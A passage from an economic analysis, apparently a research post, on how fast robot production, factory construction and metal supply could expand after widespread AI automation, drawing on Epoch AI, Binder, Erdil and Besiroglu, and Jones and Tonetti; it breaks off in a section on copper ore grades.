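
Humanoid robot output has continued to climb in 2026, but counts differ. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) reports that the research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of the year. Another firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted about 19,100, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Chinese industry groups claim far more. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that one counted over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone, and Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, cite another that counted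 over 40,000. This twofold disagreement is large for machines that have already shipped, but it matters less for a forecast of 2030 because it amounts to about half a year's growth at the recent pace.

Counterpoint's later figures put humanoid robot shipments above 16,000 in the third quarter and above 38,000 in the first nine months, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matched the third, the year's total would be about 54,000, more than three times Epoch's figure for 2025. That growth corresponds to a doubling time of about seven months. The 2025 figure is uncertain, since the consultancy Omdia counted only about 13,000, according to Xinhua's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026).

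Most of the third-quarter growth came from robots that greet, guide or serve people in places such as theme parks and shops. Counterpoint describes their use in factories and warehouses as still at the proof-of-concept stage. The present boom shows that manufacturers can raise output quickly, but few of these robots are yet helping to make anything, let alone more robots.

### What wartime production suggests

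Epoch AI estimates the effect of a sudden jump in demand from cases in which war forced manufacturers to expand. Before the Second World War mobilization, American factories made about 1.25 times as many fighter planes each year as the year before. Afterward they made 2.8 times as many, so the yearly multiple rose by a factor of 2.2. For American tanks the multiple rose from 2.57 to 4.47, a factor of 1.7, and for Soviet tanks from 1.32 to 1.91, a factor of 1.4. American and European production of artillery shells, which had been flat, began to grow 1.7-fold a year because of the war in Ukraine.

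Epoch takes a range of 1.4 to 2.2 from the cases it considers most comparable, leaving out the two most extreme results. American synthetic rubber production went from almost no growth to growing 4.65-fold a year, though building the industry still took four years. Growth in world production of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, rose only from 1.11-fold to 1.32-fold a year. If robot makers responded within Epoch's range, yearly output of arms, drones and wheeled robots could double every 10 to 16 months, and yearly output of four-legged robots every five to eight months.

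Epoch then supposes that demand jumps at the end of 2027, when manufacturers are producing about 200,000 humanoid robots a year. Three years later they could be making 10 to 30 million a year, a 50- to 150-fold increase. Epoch is unsure whether the wartime comparison is too optimistic or too pessimistic. Robots that could do most manual work would attract far more money than tanks did, but ordinary customers can't order a whole industry to change what it makes, as a wartime government can. The comparison also doesn't show which parts would run short.

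### Gearboxes and other scarce parts

Factory space for humanoids looks manageable. Epoch AI estimates that producing ten million a year would take about 110 million square feet, or roughly twenty plants on the scale of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build the plants, and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. The estimate is based on Agility Robotics' RoboFab factory and assumes it will make 6,000 humanoids a year, 60 percent of its target. It now makes 150 to 500. But car plants produce about as many vehicles per square foot as Epoch expects of humanoids, so the assumption is reasonable for a mature factory.

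Parts are a tighter limit at first. Epoch divides the world's current annual output of each component by the number used in one humanoid. This gives the most humanoids that manufacturers could build in a year if all of that component went to humanoids.

| Component | Humanoids a year that today's supply could support |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
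| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Ball screws and lead screws | 2,500,000 each |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

Industry already makes enough cameras, ordinary bearings and wiring for a tenfold or even hundredfold increase in robot production. The scarcest parts are reducers, the precision gearboxes between a robot's motors and its joints, which let a small, light motor lift a heavy leg. An electric motor spins fast with little turning force, but a knee has to turn slowly with a lot of it. A reducer with a ratio of 50 to 1 turns the joint once for every fifty turns of the motor and multiplies the turning force by 50, minus small losses to friction.

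In humanoids, planetary reducers carry heavy loads in places such as the thighs, cycloidal reducers are common in elbows, and compact strain wave gears fit into wrists and fingers. Epoch's reference robot needs six planetary and four cycloidal reducers. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, which is enough of each for half a million robots, or about thirty times the number of humanoids made in 2025. Todd's billion humanoids a year would require about 2,000 times today's output of planetary reducers.

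More elaborate hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators (motorized joints) in each hand, and Epoch thinks that widespread use of such designs could at least triple the number of reducers per robot. If the total went from 22 to 66 and all the extra ones were strain wave gears, today's supply of 12 million would be enough for only about 215,000 robots. The number may be even lower, since finger gears are much smaller than most of the gears that existing suppliers make. But robot makers could avoid the problem by using simpler hands. Much warehouse and light manufacturing work does not need a dexterous hand, and the American company Physical Intelligence has done precise tasks with simple grippers and better software.

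Reducer output can also grow. The gears need micrometer precision, compared with nanometers for chips, and can be made without clean rooms. Chinese firms have entered a market that Japanese firms long dominated. They accept lower profit margins and invest aggressively, and many are close to both their suppliers and the robot makers, so they can test and change designs quickly. Epoch expects existing expansion plans to at least double output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030. It considers a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible if demand jumps suddenly. Supply would still be limited in the first year or two, when a robot maker would mostly have to wait for new reducer factories.

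### Two paths for the number of robots

Epoch AI uses the limits on parts and factories to forecast humanoid robot output at the end of 2030, three years after an assumed jump in demand. Much of the first year would go into building capacity, since even a Chinese factory takes at least six to nine months to build. Epoch considers 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and new factories open on schedule. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well, and probably simple designs without dexterous hands.

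These ranges depend on robots becoming useful for most manual work by the end of 2027. Smart Analytics Global, whose forecast doesn't assume this, expects humanoid shipments of about 60,000 in 2026 and half a million by 2030, according to WAM. Shipments would then double about every 16 months, much more slowly than they have recently.

Binder instead estimates how many robots a growing economy would want at $30,000 each. With equipment running round the clock, about 20 million would be in use around the fourth year after full automation and hundreds of millions by the eighth. He finds this broadly similar to Epoch's forecast at first, but the comparison needs care because his 20 million is the number in use, while Epoch's figures are for yearly output.

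Suppose humanoid output starts at 200,000 a year, rises steadily to Epoch's forecast for the third year, and keeps growing at the same pace for a fourth. If output reached 5 to 10 million in the third year, which Epoch calls plausible, makers would have built 13 to 28 million robots by the end of the fourth, which fits Binder's figure. If it reached only 1.5 to 3 million, Epoch's more cautious range, they would have built 4 to 8 million, less than half the number Binder expects. Binder's path therefore depends on the faster expansion.

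A shortage of humanoids would not necessarily slow the wider economy as much, because machines without hips, knees or fingers can do much of the work. But robotic arms also need precision reducers, so using robots of other shapes would ease the shortage without ending it.

Each path omits some factors that the other includes. Epoch expects production to speed up after the first few waves, as robots help build factories and parts, but does not estimate by how much. It also does not model AI managers, who might get more from the same factories. Binder includes robots that build robots, along with the electricity and metal they need, but assumes that money spent on machinery can buy whatever parts a robot requires. That assumption becomes harder to meet in the later years. If 300 million humanoids were in use by the eighth year and their number had doubled in the last twelve months, their makers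 would have needed about 3.3 billion reducers that year, at 22 per robot. The world now makes about 17 million a year. Reducer output would have to double about once a year for eight years, and Epoch's most optimistic estimate covers only the first three.

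## The case that scarce inputs would keep growth slow

Robots and AI would make labor abundant, but they would not create more land or put more ore in the ground. Skeptics argue that growth would slow to the pace of whichever inputs are hardest to increase, however many robots were available. This would happen even if nothing ran out, as long as the supply of an essential input grew slowly and nothing could replace it.

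### Fixed factors when labor is cheap

A fixed factor is an input, such as land, whose quantity does not rise when buyers offer more money for it. If a farmer keeps adding workers to the same field, each new worker adds less wheat than the one before. If robots multiplied while land and ore did not, each robot would earn less and less for its owner, and the owners of land and ore would receive a larger share of the economy's output.

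One critic of Forethought's note argues that robot factories need raw materials to build more factories, and expects energy and material prices to soar as soon as demand jumps. The critic also expects land and capital to become costly, because robots need them to do anything useful. Labor was cheap and plentiful in Europe for most of the last thousand years, the critic adds, so it would not be extraordinary for that to happen again.

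Davidson replies that his estimate already includes resource costs. It measures how long a dollar of equipment takes to produce a dollar of value, and some of that equipment could be used for mining. He agrees that materials get more expensive as deposits shrink, but expects people to keep finding new deposits and substitutes. The critic answers that this would take too long. Finding a deposit and showing that it is worth mining typically takes more than a decade, and planning, permits and construction take about four more years. Davidson counters that the number of robots could double in less than three years even if each mine took three years to build, because builders could start enough mines at once to have eight times as many three years later.

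That would work only if prospectors had already found enough deposits. Davidson's claim about resource costs is also only partly right, because his ratio leaves out mines and power companies and uses today's prices. Today's price of copper reflects the cost of mining today's amount, so the ratio does not show what a ton would cost if buyers wanted ten times as much.

### Cost disease and weak links

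Economists more often make the argument about human tasks than about ore. They base it on cost disease, the tendency of work that is hard to automate to become expensive as everything else gets cheaper. If machines make shirts ten times as fast but a babysitter still looks after two children, babysitting becomes expensive relative to shirts. Families that want both will spend a growing share of their income on babysitting. Economists calculate GDP growth by weighting each product by what people spend on it, so GDP growth drifts toward the growth rate of babysitting.

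In a preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a model in which every task is essential. Output can never exceed that of the scarcest task, which they call a weak link, even if everything else is in infinite supply. They find support for this in the history of computers. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. Computing became so cheap that businesses now spend a smaller share of their income on it, even though they use far more.

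If AI continues past patterns of automation, economic growth in their model reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI instead makes every industry improve as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, once machines have taken over the last human tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise argues that large gains must wait until machines can do the vast majority of the tasks people do. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) agrees.

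Replies to this work mostly dispute when automation will happen. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects automation much sooner and so predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest case. *Explosive growth from substitution* argues that the economy would be far less constrained if most of it became an AI sector that, like its suppliers, needed little labor. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement to economists' belief that weak links seriously limit growth.

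None of this shows that growth would be slow after full automation. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes when the last human task is automated. A weak link could hold back a fully automated economy only if it were something that neither robots nor AI could supply quickly, such as ore or electricity. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) gives energy production as a likely example of what he calls bottleneck work, which must either expand or become ever more valuable for the economy to keep growing. He concludes that after AGI, output would grow as fast as computing power. But he assumes that computing power and the energy it needs can grow without limit, so his result doesn't address how quickly anyone could build the power plants.

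Binder accepts that cost disease would make human services expensive compared with manufactured goods, but points out that physical production could still expand enormously. A country could have expensive childcare, modest GDP growth and ten times as many steel mills. Forecasts of slow GDP growth therefore don't necessarily contradict his forecasts of physical output.

### Elasticity of substitution

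How much a fixed input slows growth depends on how easily producers can manage with less of it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is roughly the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 10 percent rise in the price of copper relative to aluminum leads producers to use about 5 percent less copper for each ton of aluminum. At an elasticity of zero, they use the two metals in the same ratio whatever the price.

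Suppose one input accounts for 1 percent of costs and its supply stays fixed, while every other input grows tenfold. In the standard formula, which assumes a constant elasticity, output grows by a factor of

*Y* = (*s* + (1 − *s*)*x*^(−*r*))^(−1/*r*)

where *s* is the fixed input's initial share of costs, *x* is the growth in the other inputs, and *r* is (1 − elasticity)/elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, *r* is 1, and output grows by a factor of 1/(0.01 + 0.99/10), or about 9.2. The table shows what happens at other elasticities. Its last column gives the most that output could ever grow, even with unlimited amounts of everything else.

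| Elasticity | Growth in output | Fixed input's share of costs afterward | Most output could ever grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8-fold | 1% | no limit |
| 0.5 | 9.2-fold | 9% | 100-fold |
| 0.3 | 6.1-fold | 69% | 7.2-fold |
| 0.2 | 3.2-fold | 99% | 3.2-fold |
| 0 | none | 100% | none |

The ceiling on output is lower when the fixed input starts with a larger share of costs. If that share is 5 percent and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, output can never exceed 20 times its starting level, a little over four doublings.

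Researchers disagree about which elasticity to use. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3 for substitution between tasks, partly because one review of the literature puts the average elasticity between capital and labor at 0.3. A 2023 review by the economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu cites a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for capital and labor. Neither estimate measures how well aluminum can replace copper or how well a robot can do without a precision gearbox. Elasticity also depends on how long producers have to adjust. A factory that winds motors with copper may have no alternative this month, but it could redesign the motor for aluminum within a few years. If the economy doubled every year, producers would have only about a year to adjust, so the relevant elasticity would probably be lower than estimates from slower economies suggest.

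### Why a small cost share proves little

All five economies in the table start by spending 1 percent of their costs on the fixed input, yet one can grow without limit and another cannot grow at all. An input's cost share measures how much a small change in its supply matters today. If an input makes up 1 percent of costs, losing 1 percent of it reduces output by about 0.01 percent. We cannot infer from the cost share what happens when everything else has grown tenfold.

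A small cost share limits the benefit of having more of an input. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.2, an infinite supply of an input with a 1 percent cost share would raise output by only a quarter of one percent. But if the supply of that input stayed fixed, output could never exceed 3.2 times its starting level, however much the other inputs grew. Similarly, drinking water is cheap in most cities because people already have plenty of it, and its low price does not indicate what they would pay if they had almost none.

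This weakens Binder's argument that mining cannot slow growth much because it is only about 1 percent of output. He makes a stronger argument in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, where he tests what happens if mines need more equipment to produce each ton. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much, the growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75 a year. If all mining, including oil and gas, needed 20 times as much, the growth rate would fall to 0.17, and the economy would take about four years to double. Oil and gas account for most of that drop, and an economy could avoid some of it by switching to solar or nuclear power.

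These tests show that expensive ore would not slow growth much, but they do not cover an input whose supply nobody could expand at any price. Binder's calculation gives each industry a fixed recipe, the most pessimistic assumption he could make about substitution. It still produces rapid growth because he assumes that the supply of every input can expand. If the supply of one essential input could not expand, the same calculation would give no growth.

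### How much room physical inputs leave

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, ask whether limits on land, energy and capital would prevent explosive growth, which they define as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year. They accept that resources must limit output eventually, so the question is whether the limits would take effect soon enough to keep growth below that rate.

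Erdil and Besiroglu begin with the inputs that investment can increase, such as machines and AI workers. If doubling these inputs doubled output, the returns to scale, *d*, would be 1. Fixed inputs push *d* below 1. Better technology counteracts the effect on growth, because a larger economy can do more research. Using an estimate of how quickly new ideas get harder to find, they calculate that growth would keep accelerating if *d* were above about 0.68. At that value, doubling the inputs would raise output by only 60 percent before any gain from new technology, so the condition looks easy to meet. They think *d* is well above 0.68 today.

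But *d* would fall as the fixed input became scarcer, because in the formula behind the table it equals the share of costs that goes to the inputs that can grow. If the fixed input starts at 1 percent of costs and the elasticity is 0.5, *d* would drop below 0.68 once the other inputs had grown about 47-fold. At an elasticity of 0.2, it would do so before they had grown fourfold. Erdil and Besiroglu allow that growth might speed up only briefly and could stop accelerating before it reached 30 percent a year.

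Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate that output could grow about a hundredfold even if nobody learned to use energy or land more efficiently. They base this on figures showing that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use, and that towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 percent of habitable land. Growing a hundredfold would take between 17 and 18 years at 30 percent a year, and less than seven if output doubled every year. Their estimate doesn't cover how quickly anyone could build the solar panels and power lines.

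Erdil and Besiroglu use China as evidence of how fast an economy can build. China sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and sometimes reached about 15 percent. Explosive growth would require twice that peak rate, which they consider plausible with AI's help. Doubling output every year would require almost seven times the peak rate, so China's example gives much weaker support to Binder's forecast.

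Erdil and Besiroglu also use history to estimate the chance that an obstacle would stop growth from accelerating. Growth has sped up roughly 30-fold since the agricultural era and has run into one major obstacle, the limit on how fast human populations can grow. Applied to this record, a standard rule for estimating the chance of rare events gives a 40 percent probability that another obstacle would appear before growth sped up tenfold. A single past obstacle is very weak evidence, and Erdil and Besiroglu put the actual probability substantially lower. They consider physical inputs and regulation each unlikely to block explosive growth, but still put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at only about even.

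### What freed workers can and cannot replace

Binder's answer to bottlenecks is to move workers freed by automation to tasks that machines still cannot do. In *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate with Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy considers the same idea using an assembly line on which each worker knows only one job. Automating half the jobs doesn't speed up the line, because everyone still waits for the slowest worker. But if the displaced workers can learn the remaining jobs, each of those jobs has twice as many people and takes half as long.

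A fixed supply of ore could limit growth more than a fixed supply of labor, because workers can move from automated tasks to the remaining ones. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy where machines do nine-tenths of all tasks in practically unlimited amounts and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Output would grow 100-fold if workers and other resources could move to the remaining tenth. The abundance of the automated tasks would raise output tenfold, and concentrating everything else on the remaining tenth would raise it tenfold again. If that tenth depended on a fixed supply of ore instead, no more ore could be moved to it, and output would grow only tenfold. At an elasticity of zero, output would grow tenfold if workers could move, but not at all if the remaining tasks depended on fixed ore.

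The shortage of machines that delays the first doublings in *The AI Industrial Explosion* is easier to overcome than a shortage of ore. A former accountant can't replace a missing machine tool but could run an extra shift on an existing one, which helps only until the machines are running around the clock. After that, factories have to make more machines, which takes time but has no obvious upper limit.

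Besiroglu argues that investors would work to remove bottlenecks because supplying the scarcest inputs would be the most profitable. Clancy replies that investors have had this incentive for more than a century, yet American growth per person has stayed at about 2 percent a year. History fits Clancy's argument, but throughout that period investors could buy more machines and not more workers, a limit that AI would remove. We cannot tell from this record whether a shortage of metal or electricity would then limit growth, or how long investors would need to end that shortage.

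### Evidence on particular inputs

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls for engineering studies that assume advanced AI and examine specific technologies. A researcher would define a technology precisely, specify the number of AI workers and the equipment they could control, and estimate how long they would take to develop it or what resources they would need. The only public example Epoch knows of is Binder's design for a basic solar power system, which he estimates could double in weeks if robot labor were abundant.

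Epoch mainly has distant technologies in mind, such as self-replicating space probes. Its example is the rocket scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out in 1903 that liquid-fueled rockets could escape the Earth, 41 years before any rocket reached space. Epoch admits that it chose a case where the prediction proved right. The example also shows a limit of this kind of study, because Tsiolkovsky established that such rockets were possible but not how soon anyone would build one. The approach should work better for ordinary factories and mines, because researchers could check their estimates against factories and mines that already exist.

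Such studies would be most useful where shortages could persist after labor became abundant. For factories, researchers need to know how long it takes to go from breaking ground to running at full output. For copper and other metals, they need to know how costs rise as ores get poorer and how quickly refineries can expand. Robot motors and batteries need particular materials, such as the rare earth metal dysprosium, which is used in magnets that work at high temperatures, so designs that use less of these materials matter as much as new mines. Electricity estimates have to cover turbines, transformers and land as well as fuel. For semiconductors, a commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that it might be hard to make more of the machines that print the most advanced chips, while output of older kinds of chip could grow much faster. Permits require a different kind of evidence,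 because an engineering study can show how fast a company could dig a mine but not whether the people living nearby would allow it.

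## How construction and commissioning delays cap growth

A half-built factory has already used steel, concrete and machine time, but it makes nothing. This delay matters little in an economy growing at 3 percent a year, which was about 94 percent of its present size two years ago. But if an economy doubles every year and its factories take two years to build, the factories opening today had to be started with only a quarter of the resources it has now.

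### Growth with a delay

Suppose an economy's equipment makes new equipment worth *A* times its own value each year, and owners reinvest everything. If new equipment starts work at once, the economy grows at rate *A*. Suppose instead that it starts work *L* years after builders commit the resources. The equipment that starts work today then comes from the output of *L* years ago. If the economy grows at a steady rate *g*, its size back then was exp(−*gL*) times its size today, so

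*g* = *A* exp(−*gL*)

The growth rate appears on both sides because faster growth makes the economy of *L* years ago smaller relative to today's. With *A* = 0.8 and a delay of two years, an economy growing at a rate of 0.8 would have been a fifth of its present size two years ago and could have supplied only enough equipment for growth of 0.16. The two sides are equal at a rate of about 0.38, when the economy of two years ago was 47 percent as large as today's.

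The table gives doubling times in years.

| Delay | *A* = 0.8 | *A* = 1.6 | *A* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Half a year | 1.2 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Two years | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.68 |
| Five years | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

Making equipment ten times as productive cuts the doubling time to a tenth if there is no delay, but only from 2.9 years to 1.3 if there is a five-year delay.

An economy can double in less time than a plant takes to build, as Davidson argues about mines, but longer delays require much more productive equipment. To double every year, an economy needs an *A* (the value equipment produces each year, divided by the equipment's own value) of 0.69 with no delay, 0.98 with a half-year delay, 2.8 with two years and 22 with five years. The five-year figure is so high because the economy that paid for today's new plants was only one thirty-second as large as today's.

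Delays slow growth somewhat more when equipment wears out, because replacements take as long to arrive as additions do. If a tenth of the equipment wore out each year and the growth rate without delay were still 0.8 a year, a two-year delay would give a doubling time of about two years, compared with 1.8 years for the same delay without wear.

Binder's figures for American industry show the same pattern. Without delays, removing offices, driver's cabs and everything else that exists only for human workers raises his estimated growth rate from 0.79 to 1.15 a year. With the delays he expects under AGI, the rate rises only from 0.68 to 0.88. Delays therefore reduce the slower rate by 14 percent and the faster one by 23 percent.

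According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, training a new leading AI model takes about three months, while chip production probably has the longest delay of any process through which AI could improve AI. An AI system could therefore redesign a machine several times before the factory for the first version opened. The better designs would raise the level of technology (*A*), but they would not help until someone had built factories to use them.

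### Why about half the construction time counts

Builders add materials throughout construction. If a factory takes six months to build and they add materials at an even pace, the first concrete is in place six months before the factory starts production and the last machine only shortly before, so the average delay is three months. *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore sets the delay at roughly half the construction time.

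This halving applies only while resources are still going in. Commissioning, the testing and adjustment that come before normal production, counts in full because all the machines are already in place. A plant that takes a year to build and another six months to commission has an average delay of about a year, rather than the nine months that halving the total would give. If the most expensive machines arrive in the last few weeks of construction, the average wait before commissioning is less than half the construction time.

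### Binder's estimates of the delay

*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses one delay for buildings and other structures and another for equipment. These are its yearly growth rates with factories running round the clock and all output reinvested:

| Equipment delay | No structure delay | 0.25 years | 0.5 years | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
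| 0.10 years | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 years | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 0.50 years | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

When both delays are half a year, the growth rate is 0.58 in the table and 0.59 under the simple formula. A two-year delay for structures alone slows growth less than the formula would suggest, because structures are only about half of the new capital in a fast-growing economy. Even the slowest rate in the table, 0.46, means a doubling time of 1.5 years, which fits Binder's statement that an economy with construction delays would double in "well under two years".

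Today's prices already include some of the cost of waiting. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a two-year delay adds about 10 percent to the cost of a factory. Binder therefore calculates the further cost of each delay using only the difference between the growth rate and the interest rate.

His main results assume six months for structures and one month for equipment. Under the halving rule, six months corresponds to a year of construction, the fast end of the one to two years that most factories take now. He thinks robot crews working day and night could finish in three to six months.

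Binder later gave each industry its own construction delay and added commissioning time for 19 of them, mostly heavy industries such as metals, chemicals and power generation. The extra detail made little difference to the growth rate, which came out at 0.68.

In choosing those delays, Binder counts the time a maker spends building something but leaves out the time a buyer waits for the maker to start. A large transformer takes about three months to make, although its buyer may wait years. An airliner's body takes nine to twelve months and a ship's hull about a year, and buyers of both wait several years for work to begin. Most factory goods take one to three weeks. Binder assumes that AGI would cut most production times, and the time to commission heavy plants, to about a third of today's.

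His other assumption, that AGI would remove all regulatory time, is political, so evidence about construction speed cannot support it.

Some processes have physical minimum times. Concrete hardens through a chemical reaction with water that extra robots can't speed up much. Precast concrete takes about two weeks to cure, and the living cells that produce some drugs need 30 to 60 days to grow. Heat-resistant furnace linings have to set, chemical plants have to condition their catalysts, and a new chip factory needs time to raise its share of working chips. Builders can cure concrete panels elsewhere while they prepare the site, but a furnace lining is harder to work around because it usually has to dry inside the furnace.

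### When queues disappear

Binder is right to leave queues out of the input-output calculation for an economy in steady growth. Suppose a company makes 100 transformers a year and has orders for 300. A new buyer waits three years because the company has too few factories. The calculation already includes the factories, machines and steel needed to make more transformers, and the time needed to build those factories. Adding a three-year wait for every transformer would count the same shortage twice.

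But the company can clear the queue only if it can expand. If orders arrive at 150 a year and the company still makes 100, the wait grows by six months every year. Even if it doubled its output to 200, clearing the queue would take six years, because 150 new orders would still arrive each year.

A company may also choose not to expand because it fears that demand will fall before a new factory pays for itself. Tunguz's *The AI Cost Stack* reports that two large turbine makers have sold out their production through 2029, and quotes Barry Powell of Siemens on the dilemma of how much to build. Binder's calculation leaves out this hesitation because it assumes that every industry expands as fast as the best growth plan requires.

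The supply of gearboxes could limit how fast robot production grows. If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, the recent pace by Epoch AI's estimate, it would rise from about 16,000 in 2025 to about a million in 2028. Robot makers would then need every planetary reducer (a type of gearbox) the industry made, even if it had doubled its output by that year, as its present plans imply. Epoch considers a 10- to 30-fold increase in reducer output plausible by 2030 after a sudden jump in demand, which would mean doubling output every 12 to 18 months. Reducer makers could just about keep up with an economy that doubled every year if they achieved the 30-fold increase, but with a 10-fold increase their backlog of orders would keep growing.

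Leaving out queues is more reasonable for later doublings than for the first. The transition model in *The AI Industrial Explosion* limits each industry's output to what its existing equipment can produce, so queues appear as shortages of capacity. Binder says machine tools, which other manufacturers would need to expand, would be scarce at the start.

### How fast companies build factories now

Car plants are among the best guides to how long humanoid robot factories would take to build, because assembling a car is more like assembling a humanoid than most factory work is. *The AI Industrial Explosion* says Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, while Epoch AI says eight months passed between groundbreaking and trial production. If the 168 days are calendar days, construction took about five and a half months and preparing for trial production took another two and a half. If they are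 working days, they equal nearly eight months, so both figures cover about the same period. Neither figure includes the time from trial production to full output.

Epoch estimates that building a new factory in China usually takes ten to twelve months, or six to nine when demand is strong and funding is not a constraint. Similar projects take two years or more in most Western countries. American companies can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. According to Epoch, Ford's three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville took eight to ten months to switch from combustion-engine vehicles to electric ones. Conversion saves little time in China, where a new factory can open just as quickly.

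In Binder's table, building at Chinese rather than Western speed cuts the doubling time only from 14 months to 12, assuming an equipment delay of 0.10 years. By the halving rule, a two-year Western build means a structure delay of about one year, and a six-month Chinese build means three months. The difference is larger at the start of a buildout, because a country that needs two years to open a factory gets no output from new factories for two years. Until then, it would have to rely on conversions and on running its existing plants harder.

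The fastest projects may also be a poor guide to how quickly an economy could build many projects at once. CURT (2025), an association of companies that commission large construction projects, writes that owners and contractors can build almost anything, "just not everything at once". A single factory can draw the best crews and cranes from a whole region. Construction would make up a far larger share of a fast-growing economy than it does today, so most projects could not do the same unless the supply of crews and equipment had grown too.

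### What robot crews could shorten

Studies that divide a large project's time into design, approval, procurement, construction and commissioning are hard to find, so it is difficult to tell how much each stage contributes to the West's two years. The closest data to such a breakdown are for large American data centers. Epoch AI uses satellite images and company documents to estimate the time from the start of construction to first power, and from first power until the site reaches one gigawatt. These estimates show how quickly a site expands after its first part opens, but they leave out design and approval and don't separate construction from commissioning.

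Data center builders could also save time by moving work off the site. SemiAnalysis' *The Wild Wild West of Lego Datacenters* estimates that building from factory-made modules would cut construction time by about 36 percent, or seven to nine months. This implies that projects now taking 19 to 25 months would take 12 to 16. Amazon prefabricates the interiors of its server halls, so servers can go in after weeks instead of months.

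Prefabrication saves time because factories can make modules while crews prepare the site. But it also increases demand on module makers. With modular construction, suppliers such as Vertiv would provide about $7 million of equipment for each megawatt of data center, twice as much as before. If those suppliers couldn't expand, the wait for modules would cancel out the months saved on site.

AI could probably shorten design more than any other stage, especially when one factory is a copy of another. Approval is mostly a political matter, but waiting for it may slow growth less than an equally long construction delay, because builders have usually committed little steel or machinery before approval. Builders could also apply early if they knew what they would need. If the economy doubled every year and approvals took two years, they would have to apply now for four times as many factories as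 they were opening.

Robot crews have the clearest advantage on sites that are idle at night. A site that works 50 hours a week could in principle finish in less than a third of the time by working all 168 hours. The fastest projects have less room for improvement. CURT describes AI data centers where commissioning already runs around the clock and one late delivery or inspection delays the entire schedule, and adding robots on site wouldn't make a late delivery arrive sooner.

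Setting up production could be harder to speed up than constructing the building. According to Epoch AI, setup includes installing precision machines, checking that they work to specification, developing the production process and training workers. AI would remove most of the training, since every robot could run the same software, and settings that worked in one factory could be copied directly to identical factories. But crews would still have to warm up furnaces and run machines long enough to find faults.

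Physical processes that have a minimum duration limit how much time robots can save, even when those processes take up a small part of the schedule. Suppose a twelve-month project includes three months of curing, heating and test runs that cannot go faster. The project would take six months if robots did everything else three times as fast, and three months even if they did everything else instantly.

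Binder's range of three to six months is plausible for a simple assembly plant, because the fastest human crews have come close to it. It is much less certain for smelters and chemical plants, where heating, conditioning and testing take up more of the time.

A company could test the range by having robot crews build ten identical factories at once, without priority over other equipment buyers. It would need to publish when it ordered the machines, broke ground, installed the last machine, made the first product and reached full output. If all ten reached full output within six months of groundbreaking, Binder's assumption about construction would look sound, at least for that kind of factory. The order dates would show how long the crews had waited for machines. Equipping a second group of factories with machines from the first would then show whether suppliers could expand fast enough to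 end the queues.

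## Mining and refining of bulk metals

Metal could limit growth if the ground holds too little of it or if miners cannot get it out soon enough. Binder's growth calculations include the cost of digging poorer ore, but not the years it takes to find a deposit and get permission to mine it. Copper is the hardest case among the bulk metals. Known deposits hold enough to double the amount of copper in use, but even the fastest new mines have taken longer to open than Binder expects the economy's first doubling to take.

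### Ore grade and the rock behind each tonne

Ore grade is the share of the wanted metal in the mined rock. At a grade of 0.5 percent, roughly today's average for copper, a tonne of metal takes 200 tonnes of ore. At 0.25 percent it takes 400 tonnes, so trucks must haul and mills must grind twice as much rock. The mill separates the copper-bearing minerals into a concentrate that is about 30 percent copper, whatever the ore grade. A lower grade therefore raises costs at the mine and the mill, while smelting costs about the same per tonne of metal.

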